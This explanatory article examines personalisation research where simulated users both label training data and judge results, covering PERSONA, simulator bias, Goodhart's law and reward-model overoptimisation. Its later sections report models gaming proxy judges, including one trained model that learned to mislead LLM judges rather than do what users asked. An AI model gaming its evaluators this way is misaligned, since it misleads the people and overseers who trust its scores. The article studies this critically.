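# Training and testing personalised language models on the same simulated users

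## How do the same simulated users end up on both sides of a test?

A personalised language model is a chatbot, or a similar system, whose answers depend on information about the person asking. Two people can type the same question about retirement savings and get different replies because the model has been given information about each of them, such as their age and job, a few sentences about what they want from an assistant, or a record of answers they liked before. Commercial chatbots mostly do this by adding notes about the user to the instructions the model reads before a conversation. Researchers also train models specifically to personalise their answers, which requires examples of what different people prefer.

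Many personalisation methods get their training examples from simulated users, which are language models instructed to write or judge as a particular person would. Researchers often use simulated users again to test whether the training worked. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, report that published research typically tests personalisation methods on simulated users rather than on the people who would use them. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes both uses for language models in general, with simulated users supplying automatic feedback so that researchers don't have to recruit people for every iteration.

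Simulated users may differ from real people in some consistent way. A model trained on them can learn that difference, and a test with the same simulated users will then count it as success.

### Pairs, training and win rates

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a personalised model as one that takes in a prompt *x* and user information *u* and writes an answer to suit that user. The information can be text, such as demographic details, or only an ID number, in which case the model has to work out the user's tastes from their past choices.

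*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that "personalization" is used both for imitating a user and for giving answers that suit one. These are different tasks, and a model that plays a keen 73-year-old gardener may be no good at answering her questions. In the research covered here, the simulated user imitates a person, and the personalised model tries to give answers that suit that person.

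The raw material for training is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label that marks which one a given user prefers. Someone asks how to get fit at sixty, one answer proposes a weights programme, the other a walking group, and the label records that this user chose the walking group. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), a common training method, works through many such pairs. It adjusts the model so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before training. For one pair, the personalised form of the method minimises

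$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2\mid x,u)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

Here *y*₁ is the preferred answer and *y*₂ the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, β controls how far the one may drift from the other, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Li and colleagues add a second copy of the term with a generic user in place of *u*, so that the model has something to offer strangers.)

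Without *u*, the method favours the majority's preference. Li and colleagues prove that if 70% of the labels for a pair favour the first answer, ordinary preference training gives every user a 70% probability of preferring it. People with minority tastes therefore stand to gain the most from personalisation.

The formula has no term for who did the labelling, so a label from a retired teacher in Leeds counts the same as one from GPT-4 playing a retired teacher in Leeds.

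After training a model, researchers usually test it by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to another model's. If the judge prefers the personalised model's answer to an ordinary model's in 65 of 100 comparisons, the win rate is 65%; 50% means no difference. The judge can be a person, but very often it is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. In personalisation research, the LLM judge often gets a description of the user and chooses on that user's behalf, so it is a simulated user too.

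### Once round the circle

A persona is the written description of a person (demographics, tastes, history) that goes into a simulated user. The simulator consists of the underlying language model, the prompt template that specifies how it should behave, and the personas.

1. Researchers write personas, or have a language model write them.
2. A language model generates two or more answers to each of a set of prompts.
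3. The simulator labels the answers, picking the one that a given persona would prefer.
4. The researchers train a model on the labelled pairs.
5. The trained model answers a set of test prompts, and so does a model for comparison.
6. The simulator, again in the role of a persona, judges which answer is better.

At no point in these six steps has a person expressed a preference.

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) built a public testbed with nearly all the parts needed for this kind of training and testing, and explained their design choices. They started with US Census Bureau survey records of real people and took a subset of each record's attributes. GPT-4 then filtered out about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. The researchers gave the remaining profiles personality scores, drawn at random according to published probabilities, and values, quirks and mannerisms from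 a list they compiled by hand. GPT-4 filled in the open-ended parts.

The result is 1,586 personas. One is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is a Democrat, extremely extraverted and rather disagreeable, and likes gardening. Another is a ten-year-old who hums while she concentrates. The personas' basic demographic details come from real people, but most of the traits that would make someone prefer one answer to another do not.

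The prompts also come from real people, through PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the replies. Castricato and colleagues dropped very short prompts and prompts without a question mark, then had GPT-4 remove those unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 of the 8,011 prompts, with 3,000 used for training and 868 held out. They matched prompts to personas at random so that a model could not succeed just by learning which sort of person asks about which topic. PERSONA does not use PRISM's ratings and replaces the human raters with simulated personas.

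To make a pair, GPT-4 first answers the prompt without seeing the persona. It then receives the persona, criticises its answer from that person's point of view, and rewrites it. The rewrite is assumed to be the preferred answer. A role-playing evaluator preferred the rewrite 96% of the time, but the evaluator was also GPT-4, so the figure shows that GPT-4 is consistent in its judgments of what a persona wants. Each of the 1,586 personas has 100 pairs for training and 100 for testing, which gives 317,200 pairs in total. Half of the test pairs use held-out prompts.

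GPT-4 is also the judge in the benchmark. Castricato and colleagues chose this deliberately, to evaluate models "under the same preference distribution, which generated the data". This makes the evaluation circular, but it has considerable advantages for a benchmark. Any laboratory can rerun the test and get comparable numbers, and because one model writes all the answers, differences in general ability do not affect the comparison.

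Castricato and colleagues tested ways of prompting existing models and did not train a personalised one. A model with no information about the persona scored about 5%, and the best method had the model first summarise the parts of the persona that mattered for the question. The same simulated users end up on both sides of the test when somebody else trains on the training half of the data and reports a score from the test half.

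The study recruited 80 people online and assigned four to each of 20 personas, with ten questions each. It used the majority answer from three of the four, keeping the fourth as a spare. Participants were told to choose as the persona would and ignore their own preferences. GPT-4's agreement with these human role-players mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper is not quite consistent about which models did best. It singles out GPT-4's high agreement, then a paragraph later ranks Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large above it.

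Castricato and colleagues conclude that role-playing models can serve as a realistic testbed without human participants, but this goes further than their check supports. The check shows that people and GPT-4 read a persona in much the same way, which a useful simulator must be able to do. However, none of the 80 participants reported which answer they themselves would have wanted. If people and GPT-4 hold the same stereotype of a retired Filipino-American gardener, their agreement (kappa) will be high even if a real woman who fits that description would dislike the answers they choose.

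Castricato and colleagues are more careful when they list the limits of the same work at the end. The personas cover only the United States, whose population may be over-represented in the training data of language models and therefore easier for GPT-4 to play. The simulated feedback may not match real preferences. Role-play may be worse for marginalised groups, and the personas may carry stereotypes. Kappa measures agreement and may not capture how good or fitting an answer is. For real deployment, the researchers call for field tests and studies over time.

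### What training and test can have in common

"The same simulator" can mean several things, because researchers can reuse some parts of a simulator and change others. Five parts can appear in both training and testing.

- The persona texts. Reuse goes on between laboratories too. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 papers with synthetic personas and found that a third took an existing dataset without changing it. Only 35% discussed whether their personas represented anybody.
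- The prompt template, meaning the fixed wording around the persona. PERSONA's template for criticising an answer tells GPT-4, whoever the persona is, that "The demographic prefers short answers", and the rewriting template demands fewer tokens than the original. Presumably this was to stop the rewrites from winning on length. Whatever the reason, 1,586 supposedly different people now have one taste in common.
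- The labelling model, which turns a persona into a preference.
- The answer-generating model. It decides what there is to choose between, and no label can favour an answer that it never wrote.
- The judge, which produces the final score. If the judge and the labelling model are the same and use the same template, the trained model is sitting an exam set by its own teacher.

### From fully shared to real users

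In the most extreme case, the same scores serve as both the training signal and the reported result. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) does this with ROSA, a method that adjusts a model during a conversation rather than in an ordinary training run. The experiment uses 100 personas, hidden from the answering model, and ten turns of conversation with each. GPT-5.6 scores the model from 1 to 5 on how well it suits the persona, and ROSA converts each score *s* into a reward, (*s* − 3)/2, which it uses to adjust the model. The paper reports the average of those same scores, which rises from 2.93 on the first turn to 4.99 on the tenth. Without ROSA, the same model averages 4.70 on the tenth turn. These results show that ROSA brings a model into line with GPT-5.6's scoring faster than plain conversation does, but not whether a person would have noticed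 any improvement.

A slightly more demanding test keeps the personas and changes the prompts, as PERSONA does with its 868 held-out questions. A more demanding test still uses personas that were absent from training, run by the same simulator. *PB-GRPO* (2026) does this when training chat agents to pick up on preferences that users never state, such as wanting sympathy instead of advice. Its training library has 128 personas, four for each of 32 hidden preferences, and the evaluation uses 100 others. A language model plays the users throughout, and an LLM judge scores how well the conversation met the hidden preference.

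Testing on held-out personas would expose a model that had memorised, say, that persona 41 likes bullet points, but did badly for everyone else. But only the text of the description changes between training and test. The language model that reads it, the template around it and the model's habits in turning descriptions into verdicts all stay the same. Any tendency shared by all the training personas is therefore shared by the test personas too, and the test can't detect it. For example, PERSONA's instruction about short answers would also be attached to a 1,587th persona, so a model that had only learned to write less would do well on that persona's pairs without having learned anything about her.

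Yun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, raise a related worry about the simulated patients used with a medical diagnosis system, which was not a personalisation project. They suggest that fine-tuning the underlying model may have made those patients more obliging, sympathetic and communicative than real ones. If so, writing new case histories would not fix the problem, because the same model would play the new patients. A score on held-out personas therefore supports a claim about new descriptions played by the same simulator, but a claim about new people requires testing with new people.

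Researchers can also change the model behind the simulator, for instance by labelling with GPT-4 and judging with a Llama model. The two sides then no longer share GPT-4's peculiarities, but they still share the personas, often the template, and anything the two model families have in common. Castricato and colleagues found substantial agreement among GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mistral Large when all four played the same personas. They take this as support for their approach, and it may be, but four models with the same misconceptions would also agree. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) go further in *PersonalLLM* by dropping persona prompts altogether. They build their simulated users from reward models, which are models trained to score answers, because prompted personas had more uniform preferences than people do.

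Kirk and colleagues had 530 real people judge answers for themselves instead of using simulated users. These participants had supplied ratings for the original PRISM dataset two years earlier.

### Why researchers work this way

Yun and colleagues give the standard reason, that collecting long and varied conversations with real people is expensive and slow. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, add that human annotation is unreliable. Both points are fair, but for a single final test, people cost only a few times as much as a simulator. Kirk and colleagues paid 530 people £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes. That comes to about £5,500, or 65p for each of the 8,473 conversations, before recruitment fees and staff time. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, put the cost of generating one simulated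 conversation with GPT-5.2 at about 25 US cents. (They print it as a price per token, which cannot be right.)

The main advantage of simulated users over human participants is that they can judge answers repeatedly. A research group may try dozens of versions of a model before settling on one, and some training methods need a judgement on every trial answer. A simulator can provide all these judgements overnight, a pace no panel of participants could sustain.

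Privacy is another obstacle. Personalisation data combine details about a person with a record of what that person asked and liked. Ma and colleagues cite privacy and consent as reasons such data are hard to collect and release.

Another reason is the shortage of suitable datasets. A personalisation method needs many judgments from one person, tied to a stable ID and preferably to a profile, and Kirk and colleagues found few datasets that qualify. PRISM does, but as Castricato and colleagues point out, its ratings apply to the answers its participants saw in 2023, and none of them has rated the answers a new model writes. A simulator can always supply the missing ratings. To get them from the participants, researchers have to find those people again, which Kirk and colleagues eventually managed for about a third of the 1,500.

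### Who labelled, who judged

The same simulated users are on both sides of a test only when the simulator supplies the training labels as well as the test judgements. Papers differ on this more than their abstracts suggest. One of the three tasks in Li and colleagues' work uses feedback from PRISM's 1,500 real users, while Kirk and colleagues list their method among those tested on simulated users. When a model is trained only on feedback from real users, simulated judges may still misjudge it, but labels from the same simulator cannot have inflated its score.

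Ma and colleagues come much closer to a closed loop. Their system rewrites a user's prompts to fit that user's tastes. Part of its training reward comes from an LLM judge that is given the user's persona, and the final personalisation score comes from an LLM judge that is given the user's profile, even on what they call their real-world test set. The people in their study rated the quality of the synthetic data, not the personalised answers. Singh and colleagues also used simulated labels and simulated judges, but then tested the trained model with 50 real people.

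| Paper | Who labelled the training data | Who judged the test | Part played by real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castricato and colleagues | GPT-4, by rewriting answers for each persona (no model trained) | GPT-4 | 80 people chose answers in the role of a persona |
| Ma and colleagues | LLM judge with the persona | LLM judge with the user's profile | Rated the quality of the synthetic data |
| Singh and colleagues | Language models with personas | The same scoring procedure, then people | 50 people judged for themselves |
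| Li and colleagues, conversation task | 1,500 real users | Simulated users, according to Kirk and colleagues | Supplied the training feedback |
| Kirk and colleagues | Real users, through PRISM | 530 of those users, and separately GPT-4o playing each of them | Supplied the ratings and judged the result |

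## Why can the score rise when real users gain nothing?

A simulated user's score for an answer is the sum of two parts:

$$s = v + b$$

Here *v* is the answer's value to the real person whom the simulated user stands for, and *b* is simulator bias, the difference between the simulator's judgment and that person's. The equation holds by definition, because *b* is *s* − *v*. Scores also contain random error, but that averages out over many answers.

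Suppose a research group compares a personalised model with the model it started from. In a matched test, which uses the simulator that supplied the training labels, the average gain in score is

$$\Delta s = \Delta v + \Delta b$$

The group wants to know Δ*v* but observes only Δ*v* + Δ*b*. A bias that is the same for every answer cancels, because a simulator that adds one point to everything adds it to both models. If the bias varies from answer to answer, a model can raise its score by writing more of the answers that the simulator overrates. Training on the simulator's labels encourages this, because the labels reflect both *v* and *b*. Δ*b* could as easily be negative as positive for a model that never learned from this simulator, but there is good reason to expect it to be positive for a model that did.

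Adding test items does not show whether real users would agree with the simulator. If the judge prefers the new model in 65 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 74%. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, it shrinks to between 64% and 66%. The narrower interval only gives a better estimate of how this simulator would judge further answers.

Testing on held-out personas removes only part of the bias *b*, which is the sum of *b*₀, shared by all the simulator's personas, and *b*ᵤ, specific to one persona. It removes any gain the model got from the training personas' *b*ᵤ, but it doesn't remove *b*₀, which includes PERSONA's instruction about short answers.

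### The best of sixteen answers

In this invented example, a model writes 16 answers to a question, the simulator scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-*n* sampling, is a simple stand-in for training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Let *v* and *b* vary independently from answer to answer, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

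On average, the largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The variance of *s* is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41, and the top-scoring answer averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Since *v* and *b* have equal variance, each contributes half of that on average, so the simulated gain is 2.50 and the real gain is 1.25.

Selecting by this simulator is still worth doing. The person is better off by 1.25, against the 1.77 she would have gained by reading all 16 answers and choosing for herself. But the reported improvement is twice the real one. In general, the real share of a simulated gain is

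$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(v)}{\operatorname{var}(v)+\operatorname{var}(b)}$$

Selecting from more answers widens the gap between the simulated gain and the real gain, though the real gain stays at half the simulated one. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the simulated gain is 4.58 and the real gain is 2.29.

The simulated gain is also larger when the simulator is worse. If the standard deviation of *b* doubles while *v* stays the same, the simulated gain from 16 answers rises to 3.95 and the real gain drops to 0.79. A research group that chose the simulator showing the most progress would therefore choose a worse one.

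Real simulators may well be worse than the one in the example, where the correlation between *s* and *v* is 0.71. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers, and that the stronger LLM judges did about as well. At 0.3, picking the best of 16 would be worth roughly 0.5 to the user instead of 1.25. This conversion is rough because the annotators agreed only moderately with one another and were rating answers personalised for other people.

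### When bias works against value

So far *b* has been unrelated to *v*, which is a generous assumption. Suppose a simulator gives higher scores to answers that mention details from the persona, so that a retired gardener who asks about her pension gets a comparison with compost. If real people find this tiresome, the bias is highest where the value is lowest. The real share of the gain then becomes

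$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(v)+\operatorname{cov}(v,b)}{\operatorname{var}(v)+\operatorname{var}(b)+2\operatorname{cov}(v,b)}$$

where cov(*v*, *b*), the covariance, is negative when the two tend to move in opposite directions. Once it reaches −var(*v*), the real gain is zero, and beyond that point every improvement in the score makes the answers worse. This can happen only if bias varies at least as much as value does. That is quite plausible when a capable model writes all the candidates, since 16 decent answers may differ little in their value to the user.

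The table extends the invented example. The win rates compare the selected answer with one more answer from the same model, picked at random.

| Standard deviation of bias | Correlation of bias with value | Simulated gain | Real gain | Simulated win rate | Win rate with the real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 94% | 83% |
| 2 | 0 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 94% | 72% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 3.06 | 0 | 94% | 50% |
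| 2 | −0.75 | 2.50 | −0.62 | 94% | 33% |

The simulated win rate is the same in every row, because the simulator would rank a seventeenth answer above the best of 16 only one time in 17. The top and bottom rows also have the same simulated gain, so the simulated win rate and gain cannot distinguish a model that helps its users from one that annoys them.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They prove that the damage depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. Under their weak form of the law, optimising the measure further becomes useless for the true goal, and under the strong form it becomes harmful. Harm is more likely when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are not very rare, because an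 extreme score then probably comes from an extreme error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. It finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, and gives an example of overoptimisation with a heavy-tailed error. The bottom row of the table shows a cruder failure, in which the score is a bad guide even before anyone has pushed it to an extreme. This seems the more likely danger with simulated users who mark on a scale of 1 to 5, because their marks can't be wrong by much more than four points.

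### What everyone likes and what one person likes

Personalisation has a further difficulty, which would remain even if the simulator had no bias at all. The value of an answer has a part common to all users and a part specific to one:

$$v = g + p$$

Nearly everyone prefers a clear and correct answer about pensions to a muddled one, so that preference is part of *g*. The choice between a table and a friendly paragraph depends on who is asking, so it is part of *p*, which is what a claim that a model is personalised refers to.

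Suppose that training on preference pairs only teaches a model to write more clearly. Every simulated user prefers the new answers, whatever the persona. The win rate is 65%, and each judgment came from a judge with a persona, so the research group reports a successful personalised model. The users may be better served, but none of them benefits from the information the model has about them. With a biased simulator, the gain has three components, and the reported number is still their sum, Δ*g* + Δ*p* + Δ*b*.

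The two kinds of value are hard to separate in a benchmark, even when its designers try. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write two answers to each question, one to satisfy a list of things the particular user wanted and one to avoid them. It then tested whether reward models picked the first. Most of these models received no information about the user, so they should have scored about 50% if the answers differed only in how well they suited that user. The best model scored 76%.

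Ma, Gao and colleagues attribute this to a partial overlap between personal and universal preferences. Their human ratings are consistent with that explanation. For meeting the user's wishes, annotators gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected answers about 1.5. They also rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for general helpfulness, depending on the subject. A judge that knew nothing about the user could therefore get many of the pairs right by choosing the more helpful answer, although the paper describes the pairs as differing only in personal fit.

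The score also depends on what the judge knows about the user. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 test cases from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, each with a coarse profile of the user (age band, region, education and so on). They generated answers with and without the profile, and a judge model trained on records of real users' choices compared them. The judge preferred the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons when it wasn't given the profile, and in 54.8% when it was given the profile and the same answers.

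A scrambled profile removed 57% of that shift. Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from the match between user and profile. That is fair for the larger part of it, but the remaining 43%, about three percentage points, appeared even when the profile was wrong. Some of the judges' apparent preference for answers that suit the user may therefore be a preference for answers that go with any profile text, which would be bias. In a separate test against real users' choices, profiles raised judges' accuracy on questions of style by an average of 10.7 percentage points across 19 systems, and made little difference elsewhere.

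How much *p* is there to find? Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a reward model with almost exactly the split above. Each user's reward is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\,V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

where *e*(*x*, *y*) is a numerical representation of prompt and answer, *V* holds a few basic directions of preference, *w̄* is the weighting shared by everyone, and *δ*ᵤ is one user's departure from it. Setting every *δ*ᵤ to zero leaves a model of common taste, and the loss of accuracy measures the worth of the individual part.

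Community Alignment is a dataset of real people's choices, and the sample contained 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each. The loss on this dataset was less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the noise. Eldagla and colleagues also predicted each person's choices using the preferences of another user chosen at random. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own fitted preferences did no better than the other user's. But for 60 artificial users, whose labels the researchers computed from preferences they had assigned, a user's own preferences did better than another user's by 40 percentage points.

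Real people may still have individual tastes despite this result. The method looks for preferences that form a straight direction in one reward model's internal representation, so it could miss weak ones or ones that take another form. When the researchers injected an artificial preference into the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The same number of pairs was therefore enough to recover a strong signal, so lack of data does not fully explain the result.

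If simulated users differ from one another more clearly than real people do, personalisation can produce large gains in simulation but little benefit for real users. Simulated users can also be too similar. Zollo and colleagues abandoned prompted personas because their preferences were too uniform, and a simulator with that flaw would hide individual gains that people might notice.

### Overoptimisation in general assistants

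Researchers studied the gap between a score and what it is meant to measure in general-purpose assistants before personalisation became a common goal, and the work in the rest of this section is not about personalisation. In the standard reference, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how a language model's real quality changes as it is trained harder against a reward model. Human ratings for so many measurements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and defined its scores as the truth.

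The gold model, which has 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as imperfect proxies for the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

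Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. Two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the damage builds up. Both constants vary by method and proxy. Under best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

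They also derived the share formula from the worked example, and used it to interpret α. Part of the optimisation selects for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's. But under that formula real quality can never fall as the proxy's score rises, and in the experiments it did. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training examples, the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length is no longer useful.

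Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also describes DPO and related methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. Personalisation research uses these methods heavily, and they have the same problem even without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats DPO as subject to the same decline.

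*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with LLM judges. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as the gold judge and supplied the labels for training smaller judges. When language models were trained against smaller judges that scored without reasoning first, most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell. The fall came later with larger judges. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it, which agrees with the 2022 result that such a penalty works much like stopping training early.

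Their experiments are also relevant to how people validate simulators. One judge of this kind, helped by written marking criteria, agreed with the gold judge at 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. A judge that reasoned before scoring reached 0.89. Yet gold scores eventually fell in training against the first judge and rose in training against the second. Checks such as PERSONA's kappa measure agreement on ordinary answers, which is weak evidence of how reliable a judge will be once a model has trained against it.

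The main revision concerns the amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

with *M* the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence. Whichever is smaller sets the limit, so moving further from the starting model pays only if there is enough preference data to support it. Data help slowly: squaring the number of comparisons, say from 500 to 250,000, raises the ceiling by about 40%. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on *M* explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gains with clean labels and about 95% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted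 about as well.

The gain in Aouad and colleagues' formula is a gain in the gold model's score, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work. If the labels come from a simulator, a larger *M* brings the trained model closer to the simulator's preferences but does not reduce the difference between the simulator and real people.

### Without a gold judge

Each of these experiments tracks two scores, and overoptimisation becomes visible when they diverge. A matched test of a personalised model has only one score, because the flawed judge that guided the training also does the final scoring. A model that is far past its peak therefore looks like one that is still improving. The clearest example is the ROSA experiment, which used the same GPT-5.6 scores to steer the model and to measure its success, so its curve could have come from either kind of model.

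When training uses a fixed set of labelled pairs, as with PERSONA, the simulator's role is closer to that of the gold model, because it produces the labels and later scores the trained model. This test can detect that a model has overfitted a limited set of labels, as the gold score did in 2022, but it can't detect a difference between the simulator and people, which is the whole of *b* for personalised models. Gao and colleagues named the same gap, between their ground-truth labels and what humans actually want, as the main limitation of their study.

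In a conversation, *b* can also enter through what the simulated user says. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on the damage for dialogue agents trained with simulated users. Let *J* be the total reward a model collects over *H* turns, *R*ₘₐₓ the largest possible reward per turn, and *δ*ᵢ the difference between the simulated and the real user's replies at turn *i*. Then

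$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

An early error matters more because it affects every later turn. If the error *δ* is the same at every turn, the limit is *δ* times *R*ₘₐₓ for one turn and 55 times that for ten. Real gaps may be far smaller than this worst case. But *δ* depends on the model as well as the simulator, since it is measured on that model's conversations. A model that steers conversations to where simulated and real users differ most will raise *δ*. Wang and colleagues give the example of a simulated user who accepts a badly flawed edit that a person would have sent back.

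Adding a second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Liu and colleagues trained models against the judges that reasoned before scoring. These models did well with both the training judge and the gold judge, and one built on the small Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark marked by GPT-4.1. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model had learned to mislead LLM judges and was not doing what users had asked.

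## What habits can a model pick up from its simulated users?

A bias inflates a matched test only if the same simulator shows it in both the training labels and the final scores. Researchers have mostly studied the two parts of this problem separately. Some have compared language models with people as judges of personalised answers. Others have trained general assistants on a model's output and had the same model score the result.

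Lechen Zhang, Jiarui Liu and Tal August compared language models' judgments with people's in detail in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, released in June 2026. They collected 550 conversations by 50 real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and split personalisation into three stages: working out facts about a user from old conversations, picking the facts that matter for a new question, and writing an answer that uses them. Three paid annotators judged the output of each stage. Five language models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) made the same judgments at the second and third stages.

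### Using too much of the profile

Llama 3.3 wrote the lists of facts, which the paper calls attributes. The annotators checked 1,983 of them, from real conversations and from three synthetic datasets that other researchers had built for testing personalisation. They doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the attributes from real conversations. More than half of the doubtful attributes were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In another case, the model inferred from a fictional cover letter that its author had five years of experience in marketing. Conversations generated from a persona presumably led to fewer of these errors, since the persona's details are in the text for a model to find.

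At the second stage, people and models judged whether a given user attribute should affect the answer to a given prompt. The researchers built nearly 4,000 such pairs from 41 prompts and the attributes of 47 real users. People and models had the same instructions, to answer yes if the attribute would change the reply in any way, including its tone or examples. Each annotator said yes to about 20% of the attributes, while the models said yes to between 40% and 60%. For example, a user described as creative asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model the researchers also tried, counted the creativity as relevant because a creative person might appreciate more examples.

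Models agreed with each other more than people did, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.597 compared with 0.426. Agreement between models and people was lower still, at 0.300. A research group that checked its simulator's choices against a second model would therefore find more agreement than people reach with each other, and might mistake this for accuracy.

Both figures that involve people may be too high. The researchers chose their three annotators from a pilot group of seven, partly because they agreed with one another. According to a caption in the paper, the annotation screen also showed the models' votes "for reference", which would tend to move the annotators' answers closer to the models'.

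Most of the disagreement arises because the models accept attributes more often than people do. If a person accepts 20% of the attributes and a model accepts 50%, their kappa can't exceed 0.4, even if the model accepts everything that the person does. Against that maximum, 0.300 is fairly good. On a test set, the models found between 82% and 98% of the attributes that most annotators had chosen, but more than 60% of the attributes they picked had been rejected by most annotators. A matched test would miss this habit, because the judge would accept attributes just as readily as the labelling model.

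Rewording the instructions helped little. When Zhang, Liu and August trained Qwen3-4B on the annotators' choices instead, the share of its selections that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%. So even a small model can learn to roughly match people's choices, though this one needed human labels.

### Mentioning the user's details

To prevent over-selection in the third stage, the researchers gave the models only attributes that most annotators had accepted. Each model wrote personalised answers, and the annotators compared them with generic ones on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference and higher numbers favour the personalised answer. Each annotator rated every attribute separately, giving 367 ratings. In 54.6% of cases, the annotators judged the personalised answer no better than the generic one.

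The five models rated the answers too:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

People rated the average benefit of personalisation at 0.18 points above neutral. The models rated it at 0.41 to 1.02 points, two to six times as much. Llama 3.3's ratings were the most inflated, but they also followed people's ratings most closely. The paper describes the correlations of open-weight judges as very low, which is true only of the other two. So a judge can rank answers as well as any of its rivals and still greatly overstate how much better the good ones are.

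One source of inflated ratings is an answer that opens with something like "Given your interest in machine learning" and then continues as it would have for anybody. Several of the open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that named one of the user's attributes. Among the annotators, the difference was only 0.03 points.

The more often a model named attributes in its own answers, the more it rewarded answers for naming them when it acted as a judge, with a rank correlation of 0.90. If this holds generally, a simulator that writes training answers will name attributes in them as often as it usually does, and will later score the trained model with the same preference.

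However, five models are very few. With five, a rank correlation of 0.90 means the two rankings are identical except for one swap between neighbours. Two unrelated rankings would match at least that well about 4% of the time, or 8% if equally strong negative correlations also count.

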